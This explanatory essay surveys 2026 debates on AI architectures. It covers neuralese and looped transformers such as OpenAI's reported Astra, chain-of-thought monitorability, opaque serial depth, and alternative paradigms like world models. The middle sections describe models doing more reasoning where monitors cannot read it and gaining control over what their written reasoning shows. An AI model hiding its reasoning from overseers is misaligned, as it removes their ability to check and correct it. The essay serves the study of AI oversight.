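Uncertainty about the definition makes the market prices hard to interpret. Suppose a trader is certain that the leading model will contain some softmax attention, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that most of its layers will be linear. If the trader also gives a 28 per cent chance that Rush and Frankle would accept such a model as transformer-like, the probability of a Frankle win is

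0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.64

which is the price from April 2026. If the chance of acceptance were 80 per cent, the same beliefs about technology would give 0.90, the Metaculus figure. These numbers are invented, but they show that two forecasters could agree about what companies will build and still be 26 points apart.

Whether a safety finding applies to future systems depends less on whether they are still called transformers than on what the finding relies on. Reward hacking doesn't depend on attention, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear when a developer replaces attention layers. The argument for readable reasoning also mostly holds. A linear layer passes its memory from one token to the next within the same layer, so a result from a late layer can still reach the first layers only as a written token. Looped transformers do change this. But a layer that can track a long series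 of changes in its memory does some sequential work that an ordinary transformer might have had to write out, so a monitor could see a little less of that reasoning.

Findings about a model's internal workings are more fragile. Researchers often study a transformer by looking at which earlier tokens it attends to, but a linear layer keeps no separate record of those tokens to inspect. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid models, the softmax attention layers retrieve information and the linear layers help construct the query that determines what gets retrieved. A researcher who examined only the softmax layers could see which passage the model retrieved, but would miss part of the reason it retrieved that passage.

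## Reasoning that is not written in words: forecasts and OpenAI's Astra

A hybrid model still has to write an intermediate result as a token before its first layers can work on it again. Some forecasters expected developers to remove that requirement too, because a token carries very little information compared with the numbers inside a model. A model that passed those numbers back to its first layers could reason at length without writing anything a person could read.

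### A forecast with a date

The best-known forecast of this kind is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, published with several co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which hands more and more of its research to its own AI systems. In March 2027, thousands of automated researchers help OpenBrain add "neuralese recurrence and memory" to its next model, which can then think for long periods without writing its thoughts down.

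*AI 2027* bases its argument on bandwidth. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. The residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and updates, contains several thousand numbers. With 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it holds 80,000 bits, about 4,800 times as much as the token. *AI 2027* itself says only that the gain could exceed 1,000 times.

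These figures measure capacity, but they don't show how many of the extra bits would help with the next step of a problem. Attention also lets later positions read much of what the model computed at earlier ones, as the scenario acknowledges, so the bottleneck applies only to results that have to get from late layers back to early ones. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* borrows an intuition from Eric Drexler that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use long lists of numbers consisted of tokens that stand for "mouth noises". This suggests that a better medium exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can train a model to use it at a reasonable cost.

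Researchers at Meta had published a working example in 2024, yet no leading laboratory seemed to use the idea in its main models. Kokotajlo and his co-authors guessed that this was because it made training too slow. During pretraining, a transformer can predict every word of "This is an example" at the same time, because the training text already supplies the words before each one. If each prediction also needed the internal state left over from the previous token, the model would have to finish with "This" before it could start on "is", and much of an expensive processor would sit idle.

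The penalty is smallest in RL, where a model has to write its attempts one token at a time anyway. The scenario therefore forecast a much better trade-off by April 2027, as techniques improved and post-training took a larger share of compute. *13 Arguments* agrees that neuralese is at a heavy disadvantage while pretraining dominates, and says that until recently labs spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training.

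*An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes an earlier wording of the passage, which gives the same date but a vaguer reason. It says only that research will have reduced the loss of efficiency and increased the gain in performance. The site's current wording is a better forecast because outsiders can partly follow the share of post-training.

The scenario also allows for outcomes other than neuralese. Models might learn to think in an efficient artificial language, or developers might train English chains of thought to look nice until they stopped being informative. In either case, the story would be about the same. The first systems to automate AI research might also still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make the story more optimistic.

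*My AI Predictions for 2027*, by contrast, predicted that language models would continue to reason in text. It also predicted that people would broadly acknowledge that language models were reaching a plateau, which looks unlikely now that these models prove new theorems. The prediction about reasoning in text may still turn out to be right, even if the one about a plateau is badly wrong.

### The joint warning of July 2025

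Three months after the scenario appeared, Korbak and colleagues published their paper on monitoring chains of thought. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations. They included three people who disagreed publicly about Astra a year later: Kokotajlo, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

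The paper called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity that new architectures or changes in training could threaten. Small research models could already do some of their reasoning in internal numbers, and a stronger model of that kind might not need to put any of its reasoning into words.

Korbak and colleagues gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score the paper as a forecast. They recommended that developers consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacked a readable chain of thought, and record the decision in the system card, the safety document published with a model. But the paper did not commit any company to avoiding any design, and they warned that a firm promise to keep chains of thought in their current form might hinder better safety methods.

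### How a looped transformer works

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, Astra, with "recurrent depth", or a looped transformer. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* that OpenAI used the technique in part of the model and was attracted by its efficiency.

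OpenAI did not officially confirm the design at the time. Raschka thought the report was probably right, partly because earlier studies had shown promising results. He explains looping with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026:

1. The model converts the text into lists of numbers, one list for each token.
2. The lists pass through 22 transformer blocks (usually called layers), each with its own learned values.
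3. The output of block 22 goes back into block 1, and the lists pass through the same 22 blocks again.
4. After the second pass, the model uses the result to choose the next token.

Each token therefore goes through 44 block applications, although the model stores learned values for only 22 blocks. Other models loop more.

| Model | Distinct blocks | Order of use | Block applications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
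| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | all 22, twice | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | all 48, four times | 192 |
| Recurrent-depth research model (2025), 3.5B | 8 | 2 once, 4 looped 32 times, 2 once | 132 |

Looping mainly saves the memory needed to store the model's weights. Running 22 blocks twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different ones, and the model has to store separate attention keys and values for each pass. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the keys and values between passes, which halved the memory needed for them but made the model worse. A third pass gave a small improvement that did not justify the extra computation.

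Whether more loops help depends on the task. Users of the 2025 research model can set the number of loops. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, mostly stopped improving after about eight loops, while its scores on arithmetic and programming kept rising. Raschka also describes a study in which looping hardly changed how much a model could memorise but improved its results on multi-step mathematics problems. This makes sense, since looping adds computation but no new place to store facts.

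The best evidence on training computation comes from *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper. It compared looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with about the same computation per token, the same number of parameters and the same memory for keys and values. The looped models ran the middle half of their blocks twice and were narrower to offset the extra computation. *SMELT* estimated that they needed 6.8 to 18 per cent less computing power in training to reach a given loss. A company that spends billions on training would want that saving, though it is far smaller than the gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

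### Looping within a token and carrying state between tokens

The loop in Nanbeige begins and ends within a single token. The next token starts again at block 1, where the only result it receives from the top of the stack is the token just chosen. *AI 2027* instead described a design that feeds the final internal state for one token into the early layers for the next, so a chain of internal states could run through an entire answer.

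The two designs also differ in how efficiently they can be trained. A looped transformer can process all the tokens of a training text together in the first pass, then all of them together in the second. It therefore keeps the parallel training that, according to the scenario, neuralese would sacrifice. If the report about Astra is correct, OpenAI chose a kind of recurrence that avoids that loss.

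Researchers are also working on the other kind. *Full-bandwidth transformer*, a paper from August 2026, describes a model that mixes the previous token's final state with the newly chosen token before starting the next step. In a base model with a billion parameters, this shortened the written reasoning on a set of mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. The shortening disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

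*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposed a design intended to limit the resources needed for training. One part of the model processes the known text in parallel, and a second part carries its state from token to token through both the prompt and the response. If the second part has 20 blocks, 1,000 tokens produce an unbroken internal path of 20,000 blocks. Zhang writes that gains in reasoning and hardware efficiency "remain to be established".

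*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* considers looped models that share attention keys and values between passes, as Nanbeige's developers tried to do. The first pass for a new token might then read results from the last pass for an earlier token. Information would move from late computation back to early computation without being written as words, so limiting the loops per token would no longer limit the hidden reasoning in a whole answer. Outsiders don't know whether Astra shares keys and values between passes.

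### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a poor way to compare such designs because developers can define a layer as they like. In 2026 Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of computing steps, each needing the previous step's result, that never passes through something a person can interpret, such as a written token.

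Redwood Research has published a more exact version. It breaks the model down into elementary operations, each of which takes two numbers and returns one. A token resets the count only if the model learned to produce that kind of token by imitating material people can understand, so a developer can't reduce the figure by inventing new symbols and calling them text. For an ordinary transformer the depth is roughly

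D = L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of the list of numbers that passes between them, and n the number of tokens in the context. The brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a chip can add many pairs of numbers at once, so summing eight numbers takes three rounds, and doubling the quantity adds one round.

In a hypothetical model with 60 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86.

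| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| The same blocks run twice for each token | 2 × 60 × 86 | 10,320 |
| Internal state carried through 1,000 steps | 1,000 × 60 × 86 | 5,160,000 |

Writing more tokens doesn't increase the depth in the first row, because each token resets the count. Making the model wider hardly increases it either, since doubling the width d adds only 4 to the 86. Redwood Research finds that no open model with a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and that the depth of open models has not grown much in recent years. A company that doubles its model's depth by looping therefore achieves an increase that would otherwise have taken years. Carrying state between tokens would increase the depth by orders of magnitude.

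The measure has flaws, some of which Redwood Research points out. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high figure because of long chains of trivial operations. The hybrid Kimi K3 also gets a high figure, but Redwood Research thinks the concern is partly justified in that case, so looping isn't the only change that deserves attention. Depth measures how much hidden sequential work a design allows, but how well the model uses it depends on training.

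### The argument over Astra

Pachocki responded to The Information's report within hours. He wrote that the depth of Astra and OpenAI's other current frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI had released in 2023. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Depth alone doesn't show whether a model uses it, because a model that runs 60 blocks twice is as deep as one that runs 120 blocks once. Raschka notes that a model with twice as many ordinary blocks as GPT-4 would also fit the statement. If the figure is right, Astra is far from the last row of the table. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't calculate the range of depths that the ratio implies.

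Pachocki also conceded that the ability to monitor a chain of thought was fragile and getting worse, for reasons he said did not depend on architecture. In a later essay, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, he went further and wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models, mostly because its written reasoning was shorter and less informative. The gap narrowed in most tests when Astra wrote more. Astra could also do many more tasks without any written reasoning, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it could manage this way might have grown about tenfold. However, a monitor that looked only at the model's actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor. OpenAI also found Astra more likely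 to respect safety restrictions, and gave this as its reason for releasing the model.

In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain why Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. That statement does not directly cover the drop in monitorability or the growth in what the model can do without writing. OpenAI also found that control grew along with this unwritten ability, which extra depth could plausibly increase. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear and considers the public evidence consistent with a significant contribution from greater depth. A developer could test this by training two models that differ only in looping, but only OpenAI could do this for a model of Astra's size.

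Raschka has a simpler explanation. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less, like a well-prepared student in a mathematics exam. He points out that among OpenAI's older models, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna used 80 per cent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and he doubts that anyone is very concerned about Sol because it used fewer. He had earlier called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak".

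He is probably right that capability explains part of the change, but this is only mildly reassuring. A model that solves a problem without writing out its reasoning leaves little to monitor, even if it does so because it is more capable. Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring relied on hard tasks forcing a model to write out its reasoning, and fewer tasks are hard for a stronger model.

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo were more alarmed. Before Pachocki's reply, Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

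This fear has a technical basis. To make an ordinary transformer deeper, a developer has to train more layers, but the 2025 research model can run with 8, 32 or 64 loops without retraining. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, doubling the passes in the smaller Ouro model lowered monitorability on three of eight groups of tasks. However, two passes were the best compromise for Nanbeige, and *SMELT* also got its savings from two. If leading models also stop gaining after a few loops, competition alone won't push developers to use hundreds.

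### What other developers have done

Ouro and Nanbeige used looping before Astra did, and the learned values of both are public. Zhang's design, *SMELT* and Shen's *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), from Microsoft Research, all appeared in September 2026, the month of Astra's release. They are good evidence of interest in recurrence but poor evidence that Astra caused it, since work on papers that appeared within weeks of the news must have begun earlier.

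As of early December 2026, no leading developer is publicly known to have released a model that carries its full internal state from token to token. Such a model could have been released without the public knowing, because the leading companies do not publish their architectures. The public learned about Astra's architecture from a leak.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published on 10 September, asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models and have outsiders verify the figures. A company would not have to reveal its design, since the verifiers could interview employees, and it could state the depth as a multiple of an open model's. The reports would cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Including prototypes is sensible, because a company can abandon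 a design more easily before it has built a flagship product on it. The proposal also asks each company to publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability.

The existing norm is weaker than Adler's talk of a red line suggests. The 2025 paper only made recommendations, and companies have given them different weight. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes incidents in which Anthropic's training mistakenly put pressure on the chain of thought. It explains that preserving monitorability was not a top priority for Anthropic because the company's safety case did not rely on it much. OpenAI relies heavily on monitorability and says it will not accept further decline beyond some limit, which the system card does not specify, without new ways to show that a model is aligned.

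### How much of the forecast came true

The answer depends on the level of detail.

| Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down | True of Astra, by OpenAI's own tests |
| A leading developer will add recurrence to its architecture | Probably true, on The Information's report |
| The model will pass its internal state from token to token | No public sign of it |
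| People will no longer be able to follow the reasoning by reading it | Partly: less informative, but still in words |
| The trade-off will favour neuralese by April 2027 | Four months left |

*AI 2027* can be called an early success if it is read as a forecast that reasoning would become less visible. Its more specific forecast of neuralese has not come true so far, because the scenario's technical passage describes vectors that pass from one token to the next, and a looped transformer doesn't do that. On neuralese, *My AI Predictions for 2027* is ahead.

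The scenario's explanation was more accurate than its prediction. According to the explanation, developers would avoid recurrence as long as recurrence prevented parallel training, and the form of recurrence that reached commercial models allows parallel training. In April 2025, a forecaster who took this argument seriously and knew the research on looped models could have put a fair probability on looping coming first. *Universal Transformers* had presented the idea in 2018.

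Cost therefore explains why developers have looped their models instead of building neuralese. It may also explain why they use so few loops, but at OpenAI a shared norm is another reason to use few. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Nanbeige stopped at two passes because a third was not worth the computation. When a developer has both reasons to limit looping, outsiders cannot tell which one set the limit. The norm would be seriously tested only if a company found that many loops, or state carried between tokens, made its model much better for the money.

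Capability probably contributes more to the loss of readable reasoning than it does in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, people lose access to the reasoning through an architectural breakthrough or through training that changes its language. If Pachocki and Raschka are right, a model can also become capable enough that it no longer needs to write out its reasoning, even with an architecture of almost ordinary depth. A safety researcher who relied on the 2025 forecast and watched only for neuralese would have missed most of this decline.

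The forecast date also depends on when AI research is automated, because in the scenario automated researchers make the breakthrough. In July 2025 its authors moved their median date for AI that can take over a company's coding a year and a half later. If neuralese depends on those automated researchers, it should arrive later too. But the growing share of RL in training weakens the cost argument against neuralese whether or not AI does the research, so a few more months without neuralese would be weak evidence about 2028.

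## Current bets on designs beyond language models

A language model that reasoned in neuralese would still have started with pretraining on text. Since late 2025, several prominent researchers have left large companies to build systems that don't start that way. None of these systems competes with the leading models yet, so nobody can score the forecasts behind them.

AMI Labs, World Labs, Ineffable Intelligence, Odyssey and Unreasonable Labs have together raised about $3.5 billion, a large sum for companies with little to sell and roughly a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But investors can back a design without believing it will probably win. Someone who buys shares in a company valued at $5 billion, and thinks success would make it worth $1 trillion, breaks even on average if the chance of success is 0.5 per cent. Dilution from later funding rounds would raise that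 figure, while the chance of selling the company at a modest profit would lower it. Researchers' career choices are somewhat better evidence of which designs people expect to succeed, since a researcher can work on only one or two at a time.

### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. Its developers train it mainly on video and other sensory data, because they think text leaves out too much about how physical things behave. Transformer illustrates the complaint with driving. A teenager in Florida needs 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. (The comparison flatters the teenager, who has also spent 16 years looking at the world.)

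Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that in July he told a conference why he considers language models a dead end. His alternative is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. In simplified form, its training tries to make this quantity small:

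‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is a camera's current view, a is an action, and y is the view after the action. The encoder E turns each view into a list of numbers, and the predictor P uses the first list and the action to predict the second. The double bars and the square measure how far the prediction is from the actual second list. A generative model would have to predict y itself, including the position of every leaf on a tree in the wind. JEPA's encoder can omit the leaves and keep the car that is about to pull out from behind the tree. However, an encoder that gave the same list for every view would make the error zero without learning anything, so developers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

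LeCun already favoured images and video as training data in 2016, but text proved to be the better source. His current bet is also more about training than architecture. Meta built V-JEPA 2, the most advanced published version of his approach, largely from transformer layers, so LeCun could be right about language models even if transformers remain in use.

A robot running V-JEPA 2 learned to move specific, previously unseen objects on command. Tech Times describes preprints from LeCun's circle, published in late May 2026, that support JEPA's choice of what to predict but show that current models remain brittle. AMI Labs has disclosed little about its products. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes an AMI Labs executive who says the company is in a "research and building phase". According to Begeek's *World models*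 (2026), even partners and suppliers of world-model companies sometimes don't know exactly what the companies are working on, apparently because an early announcement would help competitors.

Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet image collection, co-founded World Labs in 2024 on the belief that language alone isn't enough to develop AI models. The company sells Marble, a tool for generating three-dimensional scenes, and in November it presented a version of its Atlas model that lets people explore a generated world in real time. World Labs wrote that its earlier real-time model and Google's Genie 3 produce what a viewer would see rather than what is there, so a city that looks flawless from above becomes incoherent when someone tries to drive through it.

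In September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). World Labs (2026) expects the sale to close by the end of the year if regulators approve it. Investors had reportedly valued the company at $5 billion a few months earlier, so they stand to make a good profit whether or not world models overtake language models. AMD also has a reason to buy that doesn't depend on that outcome, since it wants to design chips for robots and self-driving cars.

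Odyssey, a smaller competitor, raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) lists Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD among the backers. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". If the comparison is fair, the next step needs far more data, and the most useful data are first-person videos of ordinary tasks, which are much scarcer than text. Some companies pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. Cheap data were pretraining's main advantage over its rivals in 2016, and world models mostly lack that advantage.

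Language models may also already learn some kind of world model. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. In a later study, researchers trained transformers to give nearly flawless driving directions in New York, but found that the transformers' internal map contained impossible streets. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee a sound model of the world. This supports LeCun's case, though a more capable transformer might have a better map.

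### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, wants to train AI without any human data. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed round ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that four of the six recruits came from DeepMind, and that three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which mastered the video game StarCraft II. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) reports that the company plans to build "superlearners" on Nvidia's newest processors, which it will rent from Google.

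Silver's best evidence is AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned chess and Go from the rules alone and beat specialised programs. A system that learns by copying people might stop near the human level, a limit it might avoid by learning from its own experience instead. Silver also wrote that other forms of AI, including language and code, "will succeed in my absence", so he isn't predicting that language models will fail.

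Getting learning started is difficult because an untrained network may practically never earn a reward, as in RL on language problems. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself. When two equally bad players meet, one of them usually wins, so even random play produces useful rewards, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. Self-play has no obvious equivalent in running a hospital or discovering a drug. Ineffable would have to build environments that reward an incompetent beginner and still challenge an expert, and it has not published any.

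Such a system would also lack much of what makes language models comparatively easy to study. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that models trained on human writing seem to pick up an approximation of human values, and that by commercialising them first "we may have dodged a bullet". A superlearner not trained on human text would also have no reason to use English in its reasoning, so findings about readable chains of thought would not apply to it.

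Richard Sutton, who taught Silver and helped found the field of RL, is betting on a related idea, continual learning, in which a system keeps changing its parameters while people use it. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. His new company, Oak Lab, is a partnership with his former student Khurram Javed.

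Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their reasoning. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and must be continually updated. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. The best-known obstacle to such updating is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network learned before. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that resets a few little-used units in the network as it learns. The published evidence for the algorithm, in a 2024 *Nature* paper, mainly concerns a different problem, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn anything new. No one has yet shown whether the same ideas cure forgetting in a large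 model.

Jerry Tworek's company, Core Automation, also works on new learning algorithms. Even if one succeeds, selling it might be awkward. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, pointed out that every business customer would need its own copy of a model that learned on the job, and would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one. Developers currently release better models every few months. Another reader calculated that if an assistant learned 100 times more slowly than a person, someone would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 or 10. A continual learner is therefore of little use until it also learns from few examples.

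### Adding symbols back

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or concepts, partly reviving the approach of the Fifth Generation project. Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to build one for scientific research. Its chief executive, Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net, which has holes however tightly it is woven. Cao thinks that people invent new ideas by revising a graph of concepts, and that a language model with a fixed architecture and fixed parameters needs a symbolic procedure to do the same.

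The company's demonstration doesn't test this claim well. An engineer asked its platform for a printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, and it produced something similar. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades.

Case and Danger report a cleaner experiment in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and prefers those that compress the examples most. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the combination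 scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone. This is good evidence that symbolic search can improve results at little cost on puzzles with short exact solutions, but weaker evidence that it can do so on problems that nobody can state so precisely. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

This forecast could come true without anyone building a new kind of model. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) counts language models that call symbolic tools among current neurosymbolic efforts. By that standard, a coding agent that runs a program to check its arithmetic is already neurosymbolic.

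Jensen and colleagues listed six possible, though not necessarily likely, successors to the current paradigm: neurosymbolic, neuromorphic, embodied, multi-agent, human-centred and quantum AI. They presented multi-agent AI as a contrast to language models, but it has since become common, mostly as teams of language models. They also explained that successors are hard to identify because researchers are busy exploiting the dominant paradigm, its supporters draw attention to what it can do, and its limits often become clear only later.

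### Shazeer, Hassabis and the large laboratories

The large companies are looking for alternatives too. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, which hired him to lead its research on new architectures. He gave no public reason for leaving (Kahn 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*). The hire shows that OpenAI thinks architecture is worth a very expensive researcher's time, but the company may only be aiming for modest changes. One of Shazeer's best-known later contributions, letting attention heads share keys and values, made transformers cheaper to run without replacing them.

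Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a podcast interview that existing techniques might simply scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and that there was a roughly 50 per cent chance that "one or two big ideas" were still missing. What this estimate implies for future designs depends on what counts as a big idea rather than an innovation. Someone who regards RL with verifiable rewards as a big idea will expect another of that size fairly soon, and might not expect it to displace the language model.

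Ilya Sutskever divides recent history differently, into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His company, Safe Superintelligence, is one of the new laboratories, but he doesn't name a design in that remark. His mention of "big computers" suggests that he expects the successor to language models to need large amounts of computing power too.

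### A survey and a market

The most quoted survey of expert opinion was published in March 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and asked about scaling them up. A respondent who expected AGI from a language model with one new training method could therefore have answered "unlikely".

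The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent were academics and 53 per cent were North American. Only 19 per cent worked for companies, according to van der Weij, although companies build nearly all the leading models. AAAI (2025) reports that 31 per cent answered the questions on embodied AI, and warns of bias because respondents chose which topics to answer. If the same share had answered the questions on AGI, the 76 per cent would represent about 112 people. The results also predate the gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad and the rise of coding agents. In a similar survey in 2022, specialists in language had underrated scale.

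More than 60 per cent of AAAI respondents thought that human-like reasoning would require a substantial symbolic component. AMI Labs raised about 76 times as much as Unreasonable Labs, so investors evidently disagreed or saw no way to profit from such a component.

Traders on Manifold gave a 51 per cent chance on 1 February 2026 that the first AGI would be a transformer, and a 44 per cent chance on 23 February. A few trades could have caused the drop. The odds are conditional on AGI being built by 2049, because the market is cancelled otherwise. If the technical facts are unclear, the outcome depends partly on how the developer describes its product, so the odds partly reflect doubt about what will be called a transformer, as with the Frankle–Rush wager. They also have no direct bearing on LeCun's bet, since a JEPA system built from transformer layers could count as a transformer.

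### Alexander's argument from Lindy's law

Many people who doubt that language models can reach AGI conclude that it must be far away. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Alexander argues that this doesn't follow, because the next paradigm may come soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If a paradigm has lasted a years, the chance that a successor arrives within t more years is

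t / (a + t)

This formula follows from the assumption that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the paradigm's life. Let a be the paradigm's current age and f the fraction of its life already past. The time remaining is a(1 − f)/f, which is less than t whenever f is greater than a/(a + t). Since f is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the probability of this is 1 − a/(a + t), or t/(a + t).

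The transformer dates from 2017, so its age, a, is 9 years. The chance of an equally important successor is 3/12, or 25 per cent, within three years and 9/18, or 50 per cent, within nine. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five years. He observes that people who expect AGI from language models alone think it will take about three to five years.

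The formula also gives a 25 per cent chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 27 years to arrive, since the chance of it arriving within 27 years is 27/36, or 75 per cent. Alexander's conclusion still holds, because it requires only a substantial chance of an early arrival.

His result depends heavily on which event he chooses as the starting point. The table below applies the formula to other landmarks on his list.

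| Paradigm and starting date | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Transformer and language model, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Chain of thought and more computation when answering, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |

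The list gets denser towards the present, with nothing between 1967 and 2010 and three entries since 2017. A historian writing in 2000 would surely have included backpropagation, the method of training multi-layer networks that spread in the 1980s. Recent events look important partly because they haven't yet been forgotten. Most of the entries also added to earlier work without displacing it. Reasoning models are still language models, and transformers are still a form of deep learning. A new entry is therefore much more likely than language models being displaced, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two.

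Alexander considers the objection that easy ideas get used up, and replies that fields usually gain researchers over time, which keeps the interval between advances roughly constant. But a constant rate would give a different formula from his, one in which the age of the current paradigm doesn't matter. If big advances arrived at random every seven years on average, which is the gap between deep learning and the transformer, the chance of one within three years would be 1 − e^(−3/7), or about 35 per cent. That is higher than his figure, so this slip doesn't weaken his conclusion.

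The delay between invention and use matters more. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks a successor would spread faster, because companies already own enough computing power to scale it up at once. With a two-year delay, the chance of having the successor in full use within three years would fall to 1/(9 + 1), or 10 per cent, and with a five-year delay it would be zero.

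He also argues that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, and then renewed progress. This may be optimistic, since OpenAI needed years to make RL work on language models. A good proposal can look bad until something else is in place, such as a large enough model, so a laboratory in a hurry might discard it.

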